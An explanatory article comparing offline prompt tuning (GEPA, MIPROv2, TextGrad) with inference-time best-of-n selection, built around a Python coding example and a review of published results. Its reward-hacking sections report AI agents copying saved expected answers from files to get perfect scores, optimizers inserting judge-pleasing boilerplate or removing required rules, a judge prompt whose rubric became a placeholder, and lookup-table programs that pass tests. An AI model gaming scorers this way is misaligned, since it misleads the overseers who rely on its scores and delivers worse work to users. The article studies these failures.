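# Offline prompt tuning compared with inference-time optimization against a scorer

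## Two ways of using a score to improve a language-model system

Offline prompt tuning and inference-time optimization are two ways of using a numerical score to improve a system built on a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. In offline prompt tuning, developers try many wordings of the system's instructions before release, score the results and keep the best wording. In inference-time optimization, the released system computes a score while it handles a request and uses that score to help choose its response. Developers can use both methods in the same system.

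The *prompt* is the instructions, sometimes with worked examples, that a developer places before every request. The *generator* is the language model that writes the outputs. It picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt and request can give different outputs. A *scorer* is any procedure that returns a number or a verdict on an output, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer.

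### One program-writing system, built twice

One example is a system that writes small Python programs. HumanEval, the benchmark released with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written problems of about the right size. Each problem gives a function's name and arguments, a short description, and unit tests (7.7 on average), which run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. One problem, reproduced in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), asks for a function called `generate_integers` that takes two positive integers and returns the even digits between them in ascending order. In the description's three examples, the inputs 2 and 8 should give 2, 4, 6, 8, the inputs 8 and 2 should give the same result, and the inputs 10 and 14 should give an empty list.

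This task is easy to get slightly wrong. "Digits" means single digits, so a program that collects all even numbers returns 10, 12 and 14 on the third example and fails. A program that counts upward from the first input to the second finds nothing when the first is larger, so it fails on the inputs 8 and 2.

In the first build, the developer collects a few dozen tasks of this kind together with their tests. She runs the generator on all of them with a plain prompt and counts how many programs pass. Then she changes the prompt, perhaps adding a sentence about reading the examples before writing any code and another about inputs that arrive in an unexpected order, and runs everything again. Tools such as GEPA and MIPROv2 automate this search. When the budget runs out, she keeps the prompt with the highest pass rate and stops changing it, which makes it a *frozen prompt*. When a user asks for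 `generate_integers`, the generator writes one program under that prompt, and the system doesn't run any tests.

The second build leaves the plain prompt unchanged. When a request arrives, the generator writes several programs and the system runs each on the three examples in the description. If one passes all three, the system returns it. If none does, the system can send the error messages back to the generator for another attempt, as in Reflexion. The framework in *S* (2025) runs every program on the public tests, feeds outputs and errors into the next round, and then creates more test inputs to help choose the best program. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) describes sampling many programs, then selecting or revising them by running them, as the typical way to use extra computation on code at inference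 time.

Either build may call the generator more than once per request. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) defines a compound AI system, or multi-step pipeline, as one or more language-model calls, possibly with calls to outside tools in between, and control logic that determines what runs when. Each language-model call has its own prompt. A pipeline for the running example might use one call to list the awkward cases and a second to write the function. Offline tuning would then improve both prompts together, although the tests check only the finished program. A *rollout* is one complete run of the system on one input, including the scoring.

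### The two optimization problems

Here x is a request, p is a prompt, G(p, x) is the output the generator produces from p and x, and s is the scorer.

| | Offline tuning | Inference-time optimization |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Choose p to maximize the average of s(xᵢ, G(p, xᵢ)) over the training tasks x₁, …, x_N | For this x, choose the output y to maximize s(x, y) |
| What the search varies | The wording of the prompt | The output itself |
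| When the scorer runs | Before release | During each run |
| What remains afterwards | A frozen prompt, which serves every later request | One output; the next request starts afresh |

Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the same two formulas in *optimize_anything*, for a tool that improves any piece of text. In their "single-task search", the text is itself the solution, and the tool maximizes its score directly. In "generalization", the text has to work on examples not used in the search, and the target is its average score on a validation set. They classify GEPA and MIPROv2 as generalization. AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models to evolve code for one problem at a time, does single-task search.

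Offline prompt tuning and inference-time optimization can use nearly the same method. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) uses one method for both, in which a language model criticizes a piece of text and then rewrites it accordingly. Tuning a prompt for grade-school mathematics this way took 12 rounds of three training questions each and raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 72.9% to 81.1%. The result was a paragraph telling the model to restate the problem, break it into steps and check each one. Optimizing individual programs for hard LeetCode problems, with a handful of local tests to run, raised the share that GPT-4o solved completely from 23% to 36%, and the result was a set of programs. The models are old and the tasks differ, so the two gains cannot be compared.

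Both formulas describe an ideal. A real offline search stops after a fixed number of rollouts, and a real system at inference time can consider only the outputs it has time to generate. The score s is also based on different information in each case. While tuning a prompt, the developer has the full tests or the correct answer for each training task. At inference time, the system has to score outputs for a problem without a known answer. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' code, the loss for prompt tuning compares each response with a known answer, while the loss for improving a single solution does not. In the running example, the system can use the three examples in the description because the user happened to write them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* that many methods depend on such public tests, which are unavailable in practice.

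Because offline tuning maximizes an average score over the training tasks, a prompt can score well by suiting only those tasks. In the extreme case, it could contain a finished program for each one. Developers therefore test the result on a *held-out set* of examples that the optimizer never uses. In their experiments with GEPA, Agrawal and colleagues split the data into three parts. The optimizer could read everything in the training part. It could use scores on the validation part to choose between candidate prompts, but could not read its content. The final results came from the test part.

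GEPA has also been used for inference-time search. The tasks to be solved served as its training set, and it was deliberately allowed to overfit to them. The same tool can therefore be used for either offline prompt tuning or inference-time optimization.

### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The score a system computes is rarely what its developer cares about. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the computable signal the *proxy reward* and the quality of the output the *true reward*. For `generate_integers`, the proxy reward in the second build is the fraction of the three examples that a program passes. The true reward is whether the program does what the user asked on every pair of positive integers. HumanEval's own unit tests are closer to the true reward than the three examples are, but they are still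 a proxy, because a program could pass seven or eight tests and fail on other inputs.

One faulty program correctly collects even digits but assumes that the smaller number comes first, so it fails on 8 and 2 and passes two of the three examples. A second program looks up its answers in a table of the three listed inputs, so it passes all three examples but stops with an error on anything else. The second program gets the higher proxy reward, although it is useless on new inputs and the first program is right whenever the inputs are in ascending order. This is *reward hacking*, which means gaining proxy reward by exploiting the scorer's errors without a matching gain in true reward.

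*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines this kind of reversal. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two ways of behaving that they rank in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, whereas the owner ranks them the other way. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom produces no such reversal, even though it omits the kitchen. But if the robot can also choose randomly among behaviors, with any probabilities, the two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This standard is strict, because a single reversal is enough to fail it, and a search with a limited budget may never find that reversal. Still, the result suggests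 that developers should expect any test suite to be hackable in principle.

Other definitions look at what happens during optimization, and they do not always agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator alone solves 60% of requests. Choosing among a few programs by their test results raises this to 70%. Choosing among a great many lowers it to 66%, because the larger pool contains more programs that pass the tests by luck or by exploiting flaws in them, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues would call the decline from 70% reward hacking and the turning point the hacking threshold. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the same system is not hacking, because 66% is still better than the 60% achieved without optimization. That definition does cover a case in which self-driving cars, with average speed as their proxy reward, block a highway's on-ramps.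 Highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps stand still, and the true reward falls below that of ordinary human driving. Any figure for how often reward hacking happens therefore depends on the baseline.

### How far a system has moved from its generator

The usual measure of how much a scorer or a new prompt has changed what a system produces is *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old.

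A coin has only two outcomes, so the sum is short. Let the old coin be fair and let the new one land heads 90% of the time:

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37

The unit is the *nat*, which is used with natural logarithms. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is only 0.02 nats from a fair one, and a coin that always lands heads is 0.69 nats away, the maximum for any coin. These numbers can be read as evidence. Ten flips of the 90% coin supply 3.7 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of about 40 to 1 that the coin is the biased one. The divergence depends on the order of the comparison, and measured from the biased coin to the fair one, it is 0.51 nats.

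For a language model, the outcomes are all the texts it might write. Suppose the generator alone gets `generate_integers` right half the time, and running the examples raises this to 90% without changing the mix among the right programs or among the wrong ones. The system has then moved 0.37 nats from its generator, as in the coin example. KL divergence doesn't measure whether the change is an improvement. A system that returned the lookup table 90% of the time, when its generator alone would have written it half the time, would also have moved 0.37 nats. Khalaf and colleagues therefore use the distance as a penalty. They start by maximizing the expected proxy reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence, so a larger λ penalizes departures from the original model less.

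### A claim about directness, and a test for it

The claim at issue is that a scorer influences a system's behaviour more directly when the system uses it on each run than when developers used it earlier to choose a prompt. The strong form of the claim is that access to the scorer at inference time makes a system far more directly goal-directed toward the score.

Sun and van der Schaar (2025) make a similar argument in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. They observe that prompting, like further training on example answers, typically happens offline, and that its gains cannot adapt while the model is generating. A reward model can score outputs during generation and filter out the bad ones. They compare this with game-playing programs. A single pass through a trained network is often enough for simple Atari games, but superhuman play at Go depends on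 searching during the game. Their argument is about adapting to the case at hand, and it doesn't go as far as the claim about goal-directedness.

One way to make "direct" checkable is to ask whether the next output would be different if the scorer were different. The request, the prompt and the generator stay fixed, and only the tests change. For example, the expected result for 10 and 14 could change from an empty list to 10, 12, 14, so that the tests require even numbers instead of even digits. Because the generator is random, the comparison has to be between the probabilities of the possible outputs before and after the change, and KL divergence can measure the difference. Rerunning the offline search with the altered tests and installing the resulting prompt would not count, since that changes the prompt as well as the scorer.

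## Offline tuning: how a metric becomes a fixed prompt

After offline tuning, the scorer has influence only through the wording of the frozen prompt, so it matters how a search turns scores into wording. GEPA is a good optimizer to study because Agrawal and colleagues published the full algorithm and other groups have since rerun it.

### GEPA's loop

GEPA works with *candidates*. A candidate is a complete set of prompts for a pipeline, one for each language-model call, or *module*. The search begins with a single candidate, usually made of very short prompts. One of the test tasks was HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. There, the starting prompt for the pipeline's second search was one line long and asked for a query, given the question and a summary of what the first search had found. GEPA scores the starting candidate on every example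 in the validation set and then repeats these steps until its budget of rollouts runs out:

1. It picks a candidate from the pool of those found so far.
2. It picks one module of that candidate. The modules take turns.
3. It runs the candidate on a *minibatch*, a random handful of training examples (three in the published experiments), and records what the module received and wrote. A feedback function returns a score for each run and a text that explains the score.
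4. A language model reads the module's current prompt, the recorded runs, the scores and the explanations, and writes a new prompt for that module.
5. GEPA runs the changed candidate on the same minibatch. If the average score hasn't risen, it discards the change.
6. If the score has risen, GEPA adds the new candidate to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

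The explanations matter because a score alone gives the rewriting model little information. Suppose GEPA were tuning the program-writing system and the minibatch included `generate_integers`. From a score of 0, the rewriting model learns only that something failed. If it can also see that the inputs 10 and 14 should have produced an empty list but produced 10, 12, 14, it can add a rule that "digits" means 0 to 9. On HotpotQA, the feedback text listed the relevant documents that the pipeline had not yet found. GEPA's standing instructions also direct the rewriting model to gather niche facts about the task and put them in the prompt, since they may not be available later.

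The resulting prompt for the second HotpotQA search was far longer than the original line. It explains that the first search often covers only one of the entities and that the next query should target a connected or broader one. It also contains a sample query, "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which looks like a leftover from a training question.

The minibatch test is a weak filter. If a system solves each task half the time at random, an edit with no effect will still beat the old score on three tasks about 34% of the time. The test saves rollouts by rejecting obvious failures, while validation scores are the main basis for selection.

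GEPA chooses which prompt to improve next at random, favoring prompts that have the top score on more validation tasks. Suppose prompt A passes validation tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B passes tasks 1 and 4, and prompt C passes tasks 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every task and better on task 3. A and B make up the *Pareto set*, the candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every task. A has the top score on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A search that always improved the prompt with the best average would pick A every time and never use whatever B's prompt contains about task 4. Agrawal and colleagues compared the two rules on four benchmarks. Picking from the Pareto set gave an average gain of 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always picking the best candidate.

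### MIPROv2's search over combinations

MIPROv2, an older optimizer in the widely used DSPy toolkit, generates candidate instructions and examples before it searches for a good combination. A language model writes a set of instructions for each module. MIPROv2 also runs the system on training tasks and keeps successful runs as worked examples to place in the prompt. In the setting that Agrawal and colleagues used, these steps produced 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. MIPROv2 then tries combinations of the two, using a statistical model to estimate which options tend to go with high scores. It chooses each new combination based on these estimates and updates them with the resulting score.

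With 18 instructions and 18 sets of worked examples per module, one module has 324 possible combinations and two modules have about 105,000, so the search can test only a sample. The runs took between 2,270 and 6,926 rollouts per task. The instructions are written before the search starts, so an error message from a failed run never changes their wording. The scores only determine which of the existing options are kept. The worked examples also make the prompts long. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter, which reduces the cost of every request because providers charge by prompt length.

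MIPROv2 is still in use. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues used it at Meta in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) to refine the prompt of a model that ranks proposed machine-learning experiments, so that an agent runs only the most promising one. The refined prompt instructs the model to analyze each proposal in a more structured way and to tolerate minor, fixable faults. This system combines the two approaches, since a fixed prompt guides a model that ranks candidates during each run.

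### Results on held-out tasks

Agrawal and colleagues tested both optimizers with Alibaba's small open model Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, giving each optimizer roughly the same number of rollouts. Besides HotpotQA, the tasks were HoVer (finding Wikipedia pages relevant to a claim), IFBench (following exact constraints on an answer's form), PUPA (getting help from an outside model without revealing personal details) and two sets of math problems. Scores are percentages on held-out test examples.

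| Task | Qwen3 8B, untuned | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, untuned | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 38.00 | 58.00 | 69.00 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 47.79 | 49.15 | 52.72 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 46.33 | 48.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 78.57 | 83.37 | 94.47 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 49.33 | 51.33 | 59.33 |
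| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 58.20 | 61.84 | 64.13 |
| Average | 45.23 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 53.03 | 58.67 | 65.22 |

GEPA improved on the untuned system in all twelve comparisons, but by very different amounts. On Qwen3 8B, nearly two-thirds of its total gain came from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that involve searching Wikipedia. The starting prompt for HotpotQA's second search didn't state the purpose of that search, which a rewrite could add. On the same model, GEPA gained less than two points on IFBench, a harder test of generalization because its test set uses 58 constraints that do not appear in the training data.

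MIPROv2 made Qwen3 8B worse on three tasks. The largest drop was on AIME-2025, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, where the score fell from 27.33 to 20.00. The pipeline attempted each problem five times, so it got 30 of 150 answers right instead of 41. With only 30 problems, a few of them can account for most of such a change. Agrawal and colleagues also tested GEPA with an optional step that merges two candidates with improvements to different modules. The merge step raised the average on GPT-4.1 Mini to 66.36, but on Qwen3 8B it lowered the IFBench score to 28.23, well below the untuned 36.90.

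Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether prompts carry over between models by using the prompts GEPA had tuned for Qwen3 8B, unchanged, with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score was 62.03, 9 points above the untuned system. That is about three quarters of the gain from tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. The score was also higher than MIPROv2 achieved by tuning for GPT-4.1 Mini. About half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA. The transfer suggests that the prompts mostly hold information about the task rather than tricks that suit one model, although the experiment only went from a weaker model to a stronger one.

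### What later experiments found

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, reran the same six tasks on Qwen3 8B and got the same ranking, with averages of 51.08 for the untuned system, 57.57 for MIPROv2 and 62.46 for GEPA. MIPROv2 had lowered the AIME-2025 score in the original experiment, but here it raised the score from 47.33 to 58.00 and lowered the PUPA score instead. The untuned AIME score was 20 points higher than in the original experiment with the same model, a bigger difference than any prompt optimizer's gain on that task in either study. The original AIME drop is therefore weak evidence that MIPROv2 is bad at mathematics.

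Chen mainly asked how much of GEPA's machinery is necessary. His control shows a language model a few random training examples, asks it for a prompt, scores that prompt on 15 to 50 validation examples, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. It then starts again, without using failed runs or revising earlier prompts. On GPT-4.1 Mini, this matched GEPA's average of about 61 points with 55% fewer rollouts and cost 32% less. GEPA was 6 points ahead on HotpotQA and also ahead on LiveBench-Math, while the control was ahead on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. The HoVer result somewhat favors the control, because Chen reported a larger run after a small one did badly. Still, it is hard to credit most of GEPA's gain to the reflection step when a scorer and a supply of varied prompts were enough on several tasks.

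GEPA does not always beat MIPROv2 either. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) compared optimizers on nine reasoning tasks with GPT-4o. MIPROv2 averaged 87.3%, GEPA 87.0% and their own method, PrefPO, 87.5%. These scores are too close to rank the optimizers, but all three improved on the 71.3% the same model scored with a plain prompt and the 82.9% it scored with existing prompts that included three worked examples.

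How much a search can gain depends a lot on its starting prompt. *ESPO* (2026) began with a deliberately bad prompt that averaged 31.12%. GEPA raised this to 70.91%, and the paper's proposed optimizer reached 74.67%. Adding worked examples to the same bad instruction scored 29.65%.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on Claude Haiku 4.5 and found large gains on two question-answering benchmarks. On HotpotQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 19.3% to between 40.6% and 53.6%. On IFEval, a test of instruction following where the initial prompt already scored 90.8%, tuning changed the average by less than a point.

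*Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no statistically significant gains from prompt search on frontier reasoning models. Six ways of optimizing the prompt tied on 190 very hard exam problems, even though there was room to improve. Its explanation is that a prompt can fix a missing procedure or output format but cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. This explanation fits the other results fairly well, and it means that gains measured in 2025 on small models with one-line prompts are a poor guide to what a developer will gain on a strong model with a careful prompt.

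### Prompts that fit their examples too closely

A search that keeps the best of many prompts tends to overrate its winner. Suppose twenty prompts are equally good, and with each one the system has an independent 50% chance of solving any task. On a validation set of 45 tasks, the size Agrawal and colleagues used for AIME, the best of the twenty will score about 64% on average. With 300 tasks, as for HotpotQA, it will score about 55%. Real prompts tend to fail on the same hard tasks, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

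*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) measured how much accuracy gains shrink between validation and test examples. Across 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 points on test examples, about two-thirds as much. Twelve of the prompts improved on validation, but three of those did worse on the test. Verbatim copying was not the main cause of the shrinkage, since 16 of the 19 prompts examined contained no eight-word sequence from the benchmark.

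A much worse case appears in *MAGE* (2026), where GEPA's tuned prompts scored 34.0% on test problems and the untouched starting prompt scored 62.4%. MIPROv2 also lowered the score, from 71.1% to 68.9%. A fixed prompt for step-by-step mathematical reasoning scored 70.0% without tuning. *MAGE* introduces a rival optimizer, so its GEPA runs may not have been set up well. But GEPA keeps the starting prompt in its pool and returns the candidate with the best validation average, so a prompt that scored 28 points lower on the test problems must have scored best on validation. That suggests the validation set was too small or unrepresentative, and more rounds of search would not fix either problem.

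*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that a score on a small training set may be an unreliable estimate of performance on new data. Selecting by score can also miss a good prompt. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent chose its final prompt from the whole history of the search. The chosen prompt had no validation score but got 52.0% on 150 test examples, while the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3%. The difference is four examples, so it mainly shows that a validation ranking can do little to separate two good prompts.

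A held-out set from the same source will also miss a different kind of overfitting. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that grow longer during tuning as the search adds instructions that each suit only a few training examples. Such a prompt can keep its score on similar held-out examples but do worse on harder or slightly different tasks. Developers receive those requests after release, when nobody is scoring the outputs.

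### What reaches deployment

The developer releases only the frozen prompt and keeps the training examples, the metric, the feedback function and the rejected candidates. The developer can read the prompt, compare it with earlier versions, and restore an old one if the new one causes trouble. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) favors GEPA for screening studies in research reviews partly for this reason. Prompts edited by hand leave a poor audit trail, and fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which leaves less for a person to inspect. The protocol uses the metric only for calibration. During tuning, the metric can weight one kind of error more heavily than another, and reviewers then report ordinary accuracy and recall on held-out records.

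The effects of a prompt can be hard to predict even when the prompt is easy to read. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts that made a model fail. The search produced an ordinary instruction to answer a question in a fixed format, with added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder text from the formatting instruction. A person reviewing that prompt might find it odd but would be unlikely to guess that it causes this failure.

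Han and Kim found a similar gap without looking for it. Their starting prompt asked for only a single JSON object, a structured format that other software can read. The metric scored only whether the answer inside the object was right. All three optimizers produced prompts that led the model to reason in plain text before writing the object, which helped accuracy. But responses were limited to 200 tokens (words or parts of words), so between 13.9% and 47.0% of HotpotQA responses ended before any answer appeared.

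The tuned prompts kept the key phrase of the starting prompt's requirements in 61 of 63 cases, so a reviewer checking that the rules were still there would have found nearly all of them. With the limit raised to 1,024 tokens, every response contained an answer and accuracy rose further, although the plain-text preamble remained. MIPROv2, the weakest of the three under the tight limit, became the strongest. The preamble also raises running costs by making responses longer. The 90th-percentile response length was 85 tokens with the initial prompt and between 235 and 355 with the tuned ones.

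Developers can add the neglected rules to the score. When Han and Kim gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement, GEPA and TextGrad found prompts that produced valid JSON far more often, but their accuracy fell by 6 and 14 points. MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in every such run. That prompt already broke the format rule on more than 90% of outputs, so almost every output scored zero and the search had little information for finding a better prompt.

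### Shortcuts that end up in the prompt

In the JSON case, the metric left out a requirement. Reward hacking can also happen during tuning, and the exploit then becomes part of the prompt. The most harmless form is learning the answer key's formatting conventions. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), one GEPA run raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of the gain came from instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in the form that the key used. The model could gain those points without getting better at mathematics. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on whether the format matters as much to users as it does to the score.

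Singhal and colleagues looked for more serious cases among 148 IFEval prompts that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 tries. Each prompt asks for writing that meets certain constraints, and the optimizers rewrote each prompt separately. TextGrad changed one prompt's requirement from at least 50 sentences to exactly 65, which leaves a margin for a model that counts badly. Other rewrites cut a 300-word limit to 200, or banned words that the original allowed. The resulting text passes the check, but users get narrower writing than they requested.

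The team asked another model, GPT-4.1, to judge whether each prompt gamed its criteria, taking the majority of three votes. It flagged 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts, 37.2% of PrefPO's and 12.8% of the originals. A version of PrefPO told to make minimal changes was flagged less often, at 31%, but it also passed the strictest test less often than standard PrefPO, 75.7% of the time against 82.4%. The original prompts define the task and can hardly be gaming it, so the 12.8% is best read as the judge's rough false-alarm rate. The gap between TextGrad and PrefPO is too large for that error rate to explain, but no person checked the flags, and the team was comparing its own method, PrefPO, with a rival. The team left GEPA and MIPROv2 out of this test because they produce one prompt for many inputs. A rewrite such as "exactly 65 sentences" suits a single request and would make little sense in a fixed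 prompt that serves thousands.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is the most detailed account of tuning prompts that serve many requests. It describes several months of automatic prompt optimization for reviewing contracts, checking legal compliance and rating code, much of it scored by a language model. The paper is a single-author preprint about internal systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Most of its pass rates come from single runs on fewer than 20 test cases, all with one family of models.

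In one of these loops, the judge compared an agent's explanation of a contract problem with a human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding actual problems did not change. With the new prompt, the agent would have included the boilerplate in every explanation, even when no judge was going to read it.

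Another loop tuned the judge itself. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the optimizer kept whichever version of its prompt produced ratings closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text with no ratings, and the evaluation program silently filled in a 3 wherever a rating was missing. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's own ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the placeholder prompt. A person caught the problem during an audit. Readable text helped here, since anyone who opened the file could see that the rubric was gone.

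A mistake in the reference answers did more lasting damage. A faulty import step had labeled some bad contract clauses as acceptable, along with an agreement that lacked legally required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission and lost points for it, so the optimizer removed the tax rules from the prompt. Even after fixing the labels, the developer would have had to restore the old prompt or run the search again to get the rules back.

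Wahi also describes an inflated score that did not depend on the prompt's wording. Agents with access to files found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers, scoring 47 out of 47 on a contract test. Without access to the files, the same system scored 68.1%. A badly written test case revealed the copying, because its expected answer was absurd and no agent could have passed it honestly. Wahi now deliberately includes such cases and treats a perfect score as a warning sign.

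His other safeguards are mostly fixed rules that a language model cannot overrule, such as a limit on edits per round and a check that the output format has not changed. After each change the system rescores the prompt and restores the old one if the pass rate has dropped. Over about fifty rounds the rules blocked or reversed 13 changes. In six of these cases the score had dropped after a language-model reviewer approved the edit, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. On the largest test, with 100 cases, no safeguard was triggered, and one optimization pass raised the score by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the 19 held-out ones. The same kind of loop therefore produced both the boilerplate and what looks like a real improvement, and a reader who saw only the training scores could not have told them apart.

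*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a broader framework by the same author (Wahi, 2026), compares reward hacking through changes to a model's weights, selection among outputs, and prompts. It lists the readability of prompts as an advantage, but adds that the effect of a small change in wording can be hard to anticipate. The boilerplate would have been easy to spot for anyone who knew what to look for. The preamble that Han and Kim found was harder to spot because the prompt still contained the rule that the model was breaking, and only running it under the real output limit exposed the problem.

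## Best-of-n: the scorer chooses among finished outputs

Best-of-n, the simplest form of inference-time optimization, has three steps:

1. Draw n outputs from the generator, independently of one another and under the same prompt, whether plain or tuned.
2. Compute the score of each output.
3. Return the output with the highest score, choosing at random if several tie.

With n = 16, the system for `generate_integers` runs sixteen programs on the three examples and returns one of those that pass the most examples. The generator does sixteen times the work, but it can write the programs in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait sixteen times as long.

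### The winner's distribution

Scores come in arbitrary units, so it helps to convert them to percentiles. Let u be the probability that a new output from the generator for the same request scores below a given output. If no two outputs tie, the percentile u of a single draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The conversion doesn't change which output best-of-n selects, because the selection depends only on the order of the scores.

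The winner's percentile is at or below u only if all n draws are, and the probability of that is uⁿ. The winner's density is the derivative of this probability:

density of the winner at u = n uⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying by u and integrating from 0 to 1 gives the winner's mean percentile, n/(n + 1). The generator's own density is 1, so the KL divergence from the generator is the average logarithm of the winner's density:

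ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step works because ln u averages −1/n under the winner's density.

| n | Mean percentile of the winner | KL divergence from the generator (nats) | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 47% |

Going from 16 draws to 64 quadruples the compute and raises the winner's mean percentile by only 0.04. It also triples the chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of scores, so with a large n the result depends heavily on the scorer's accuracy on a small, unusual group of outputs.

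Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that n/(n + 1) is also the upper limit on the win rate, the chance that the best-of-n output beats a single fresh output. They also showed that the KL formula is only an upper bound when scores can tie or the generator can repeat itself, though many earlier papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

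A pass/fail test behaves the same way. If half of the generator's programs pass, best-of-4 is 0.46 nats from the generator, compared with 0.64 under the formula. Best-of-64 is 0.69 nats away, compared with 3.17, because more draws change nothing once one program has passed. The divergence always stays below ln n, so, as Wahi notes, limiting n also limits how far selection can move a system from its generator.

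### Rare flaws and large n

The score doesn't affect what the generator writes, so best-of-n can only return outputs that the generator would sometimes produce by itself. If the generator never solves a problem, a larger n won't help. Likewise, if it never writes a lookup table, best-of-n can't return one, no matter how highly the tests would score it.

Best-of-n can still return a very rare output, though. Suppose that one output in a thousand has a flaw that makes it score above every output without the flaw. The user then receives a flawed output whenever at least one of the n draws has the flaw. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1.6% at n = 16, 6% at n = 64 and 63% at n = 1,000. A developer who read a hundred outputs drawn without selection would probably never see the flaw, even though most users of a best-of-1,000 system would receive an output that has it.

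Ties reduce this risk. A lookup table passes all three `generate_integers` examples, but so does a correct program, and the system picks between them at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the generator's programs are correct and 0.1% are lookup tables. The system then returns a lookup table about 0.2% of the time, however large n becomes, because that is their share of the passing programs. On a harder task, where only 0.1% of the programs are correct, half of the passing programs are lookup tables, and drawing more samples doesn't improve that ratio. The danger from a crude test depends on how often the generator solves the task properly as well as on how often it writes an exploit.

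### The winner's curse

Khalaf and colleagues trace reward hacking in best-of-n to the *winner's curse*. In auctions, where the term comes from, the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's worth. Best-of-n similarly tends to pick an output that is both good and scored too high, just as a prompt search overestimates the quality of its best prompt.

Suppose the quality of the generator's outputs is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each score equals quality plus an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. The highest of 16 scores is then about 2.5 units above the average score. Half of that gap is real quality and half is error, so the chosen output is about 1.25 units better than average, and its score overstates its quality by about 1.25 units. With 100 outputs, each half grows to about 1.8 units.

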